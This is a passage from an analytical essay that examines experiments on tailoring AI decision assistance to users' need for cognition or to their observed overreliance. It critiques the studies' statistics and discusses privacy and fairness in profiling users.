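To collect data, the researchers had 142 people make 24 decisions each while the type of assistance varied at random. The AI was wrong on a quarter of these decisions. There were four types of assistance:

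- none
- the AI's explanation without its recommendation
- the recommendation and explanation together (the simple explanation design)
- the recommendation and explanation on demand, if the user clicked a button.

Participants also answered nine questions without help, spread over the session, which showed how much they had learned.

The program sorted decisions into *states*, using five facts about each one:

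- whether the user's NFC, measured with four items, was above or below the median
- which of four topics decided the answer (intensity, goals, medical conditions or safety)
- whether the AI was right
- whether the user had mostly been right on that topic so far
- whether the user had done well on the first three questions.

That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. The *action* was the type of assistance, and the *reward* was

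*r* = (1 − λ) × *p* + λ × *d*

where *p* is 1 if the user made the right decision, and *d* is 1 if the user later answered a test question on the same topic correctly without help. The researchers chose λ to set how much learning counted compared with immediate accuracy.

After each recorded decision, the program updated its estimate *Q* of how good an action *a* is in a state *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

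Here α sets how far one decision moves the estimate, *s*′ is the state at the next question, and γ sets how much future rewards count. To optimise accuracy, the researchers set both λ and γ to 0. The formula then amounts to a running average of how often people in each state were right with each type of assistance. To optimise learning, they set λ to 1 and γ to 0.99. The finished *policy* is a table listing the action with the highest *Q* for each state.

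The 3,408 decisions were spread over the table's 256 combinations of state and action, which left only about 13 for each. An average of 13 right-or-wrong answers has a standard error of up to 14 percentage points, so chance must have determined many of the entries.

### What the policies showed to whom

When the AI was right, the accuracy policies for both NFC groups mostly showed its recommendation and explanation, or just the explanation. When it was wrong, the policy for high-NFC users showed nothing, while the one for low-NFC users either showed nothing or offered help on demand. Those two options were nearly the same for low-NFC users, because they requested help only 21 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for high-NFC users.

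Shaw and Nave found the opposite in their puzzles, where high-NFC people opened the chatbot less. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking like having more information to think about but dislike handing over a puzzle they could solve themselves. Given both results, designers can't assume high-NFC users will consult an AI less. The click rates also cast some doubt on the 2021 nutrition experiment, which had an on-demand design too. If low-NFC participants there rarely clicked, some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice came from never seeing it.

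The learning policies differed more between the groups. Low-NFC users more often got the explanation alone or help on demand, both of which leave some of the work to the user. For high-NFC users, the ordinary recommendation with an explanation was often good enough.

To test whether NFC accounted for these differences, Buçinca and colleagues shuffled the NFC labels among participants 1,000 times and computed new policies each time. The shuffled groups' policies differed as much as the real ones in 0.2 percent of shuffles for learning (*p* = .002) and 10 percent for accuracy (*p* = .10). This is a proper test of moderation because it checks whether the best type of assistance depends on NFC. The result supports moderation when the aim is learning, but does not clearly support it when the aim is to get the current decision right.

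### Trying the policies on new people

The first experiment had 316 participants, who each made 21 decisions with assistance. The AI was wrong in six of them. Participants got either the accuracy policy or the learning policy for their NFC group, or the simple explanation design. The second experiment had 964 participants, who each made 15 assisted decisions, and the AI was wrong in four. It added three conditions: explanations only, random assistance, and a policy that gave accuracy and learning equal weight.

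| | NFC | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate accuracy: accuracy policy or simple design? | Low | Accuracy policy better (*p* = .01) | Accuracy policy better |
| | High | Accuracy policy better (*p* = .0003) | Accuracy policy better |
| Later test: learning policy or simple design? | Low | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| | High | No clear difference | No clear difference |
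| Later test: learning policy or accuracy policy? | Low | Learning policy better (*p* = .02) | No clear difference |
| | High | No clear difference | No clear difference |

In the first experiment, high-NFC participants with the accuracy policy chose correctly 75 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for people alone and 71 percent for the AI alone. In the second, low-NFC participants reached 77 percent, compared with 73 percent for the AI alone. The researchers report that people and AI together significantly outperformed the AI alone in both cases, but the published averages have standard errors of 3 points, nearly as large as the 4-point gaps.

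But the accuracy policies relied on a record of whether the AI was right, which no real system has. There were only two options, so a system with that record could have recommended the other set whenever its first choice was wrong and never made a mistake. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the design is unrealistic. A real system would have to use its own estimate of how likely it was to be wrong.

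Harvard's engineering school presents the study as evidence that AI could reduce overreliance by adjusting to individual users. The experiments did not test whether adjusting to individuals helps. No group got a policy that used all the information except NFC, and no low-NFC participants got the high-NFC policy to see if they did worse. Since the accuracy policies for the two groups were so similar, the gain in accuracy is almost no evidence that a system needs users' NFC scores.

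NFC did affect the policy for learning, but that policy did not beat the simple design. Among low-NFC participants in the first experiment, the difference was 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.34 to 0.48. In a revised version of the paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the researchers suggest that the program had too little to choose from. They knew of only one technique that helps people learn from an AI, which is to give an explanation without a recommendation, and only one study had validated it.

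### Does overreliance show a lack of thought?

In the first exercise experiment, the correlation between overreliance and learning was 0.008, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.12. If people overrely because they don't think about the advice, as the usual case for cognitive forcing assumes, those who overrely more should learn less, since learning also requires thinking.

Both measures were rough, so they would understate any real link. Each person saw wrong advice at most six times and answered six questions in the final test. Every question had only two options, so lucky guesses were common. If each measure had a reliability of .4, a true correlation of −.28 would show up as −.11, just inside the interval. A moderate link is therefore possible, but it seems unlikely that overreliance is simply the opposite of thinking.

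The second experiment gave more direct evidence. Low-NFC participants who saw only explanations learned more than those with the simple design, but they also overrelied more (*p* = .04 for both). Because they saw no recommendation, overreliance here means choosing the worse set when the explanation favoured it. The researchers had predicted both results for all participants but found them only in the low-NFC half, and they did not test whether the halves differed.

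The wrong advice in this task came with true facts, which helps explain the result. Someone who reads that running is intense, thinks about it and chooses running for Daniel has learned something about running but still made a mistake. The pattern might differ if the AI's reasons were false. But chatbots can also give true but irrelevant reasons for wrong answers, and a design that gets low-NFC users to read those reasons more closely could increase the errors it was meant to prevent.

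### Watching what users do

A system can observe who overrelies on AI instead of guessing from a trait. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, and a second-best one and a wrong one 20 percent of the time each. The researchers counted following a second-best or wrong recommendation as overreliance, and called the half of participants who did it most "overreliers".

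In their second experiment, with 316 participants, overreliance in the first ten minutes predicted overreliance in the next ten. The test statistics imply that roughly 70 percent of people stayed in the same half of the sample for overreliance, compared with 50 percent by chance. Need for cognition was only marginally related to overreliance without time pressure (*p* = .10), and the paper reports no link under time pressure.

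Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tried to identify overreliers faster with probe questions, on which the AI was deliberately wrong. They correctly classified 92 percent of the 147 participants in an experiment from their answers to two probes. Adding NFC, response times and other information did not improve accuracy.

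On its own, NFC was significantly lower among overreliers in that experiment (*p* = .038) but not in the next one, which had 526 people (*p* = .13). The two papers report correlations as strong as −.41, but a correlation that strong among 147 people would give a *p*-value far below .001. Correlations calculated from the *p*-values are about −.14, −.17 and −.07. The table converts these to the share of people that each method would put in the correct half.

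| Method | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 50% |
| Need for cognition | 53–57% |
| Overreliance earlier in the session | about 70% |
| Two probe questions | 92% |

The last figure is probably too high. According to the paper's methods, the researchers defined overreliers by their answers to all questions in the first ten minutes, which would include the probes. Participants saw about 12 questions in that time. Three were probes, and only two or three of the others would have come with bad advice, so the probes would make up over half of the answers they were supposed to predict. Even so, earlier behaviour clearly predicts overreliance better than NFC does, as one would expect when both are measures of the same behaviour in the same task.

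In these results, NFC was related to overreliance in the expected direction, unlike in the nutrition experiment, but the link was tiny. Actively open-minded thinking was more clearly related to overreliance in the larger experiment (*p* < .001).

### Does tailoring to behaviour work?

In the experiment with 526 people, the system classified each person after two probes, about six minutes in, and then switched to one of four policies. The policy for overreliers showed advice when the AI was certain and hid it when the AI was uncertain. The policy for the others showed advice on every question, but they had to decide before seeing it when the question was easy and the AI was certain. As in the exercise study, the researchers treated the AI as uncertain exactly when it was wrong.

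| Accuracy compared with the AI's own | Overreliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for their own group | +3 points | +5 | +4 |
| Policy for the other group | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Advice always shown immediately | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random assistance | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Overreliers did significantly better with the policy tailored to them than with any alternative. Overall, though, tailored assistance was no better than always showing the advice.

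Unlike the NFC study, the experiment gave some people the policy meant for the other group. Those who were not overreliers did at least as well with the overreliers' policy (+8) as with their own (+5), and they took 40 seconds per question instead of 51. If everyone had got the overreliers' policy, the average would have been about +6, which is at least as good as tailoring and would not have required classifying anyone.

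That policy would also have narrowed the gap between the groups. Overreliers were 12 points behind the others when advice was always shown, but 5 points behind when both groups had the overreliers' policy. Past overreliance is the moderator, and overreliers, who needed more help, benefited more from the policy. By the formula used earlier for the nutrition data, the difference in benefit is 7 points with a standard error of about 3, so *z* is about 2.2. Rounding makes this approximate, but it is better evidence of moderation than the nutrition experiment provided for NFC.

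A real AI would sometimes confidently give wrong advice, and hiding some of its advice could make those errors more harmful. In the 2023 study, people without time pressure who saw advice on only some questions followed bad advice that appeared immediately more often than people who always saw advice. Adaptive assistance can also change the behaviour it responds to. In the 2025 experiment, participants who were not overreliers went on to follow 41 percent of wrong recommendations under the policy meant for them, compared with 18 percent under random assistance. Swaroop and colleagues think random assistance taught people to check the AI's answers.

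A system could instead adapt to the user's current trust in the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes assistance that does this, for example by inserting pauses. Participants solved 30 problems each and made an initial decision before they saw the advice, which is already a form of cognitive forcing. Trust is a promising basis for tailoring because, in Shaw and Nave's experiments, it was a much better predictor than NFC of who followed wrong answers.

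### Measuring people roughly

A four-item questionnaire will put some people in the wrong group. If its items are about as consistent with one another as those of the six-item NFC scale, it would put roughly one American in eight on the wrong side of the median. Most of them would be near the middle, where a mistake matters least, and a system could correct the classification as it observed the person. A longer questionnaire would not help much, because the link between NFC and overreliance is weak.

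Probe questions measure overreliance directly, but they require the system to give bad advice on purpose. Swaroop and colleagues point out that a doctor would notice a fake patient. Nobody should test a doctor with false advice about a real patient, though old cases with known outcomes could work during training. Probes also take time, and they can't detect people who reject everything the AI recommends.

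### Profiles and who controls them

Users may reasonably object to software that records how much they like thinking. Buçinca and colleagues warn that employers could use such data to discriminate, and argue that users should choose the system's goals and decide what it may track. Users would then also answer the questionnaire more honestly, since few employees would agree with "Thinking is not my idea of fun" if their manager might see the answer.

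Observing behaviour raises the same problem. A log of how often an employee accepted wrong advice could damage a career more than an NFC score would. Letting users switch the tracking off has a drawback too, because the people who would benefit most from being slowed down may be the first to do so. The simplest protection is a policy that works for everyone and needs no profile.

### Unequal friction

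The nutrition paper suggested that stricter forcing might suit low-NFC users. This would treat people unequally to make their results more equal. That isn't wrong in itself, since teachers give different pupils different exercises, but it needs evidence that the people who do the extra work benefit from it. The evidence is poor for low-NFC users. Forcing failed particularly among them in the psychiatric experiment, and in the exercise study, withholding the recommendation helped them learn but made them commit more errors. Someone might accept that trade-off in a training course but not at work, and the choice should be theirs.

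NFC is also slightly correlated with test scores, so adding more friction for low-NFC users would more often burden people who already find the task hard. A fairer system could base the friction on the decision, making everyone pause when the AI is uncertain or a mistake would be serious. This would treat users alike and still help people who overrely on AI the most, if they are the ones who would have accepted the bad advice.

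### Will people put up with it?

Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM that people usually abandon consumer software that makes them think hard, even when it improves their decisions. Riva expects professionals in fields such as medicine and law to be more tolerant of such software.

In the nutrition experiment, forcing lowered trust only among high-NFC participants, so low-NFC users may not be the ones who leave. In the first exercise experiment, low-NFC participants trusted the AI more with the learning policy than with the simple design, and those who learned more also enjoyed the task more. But the second experiment did not reproduce the gain in trust, and no experiment has measured whether people come back. Most participants earned money for finishing a single short session, whereas at home they could close the program and ask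 a chatbot that just gives the answer.
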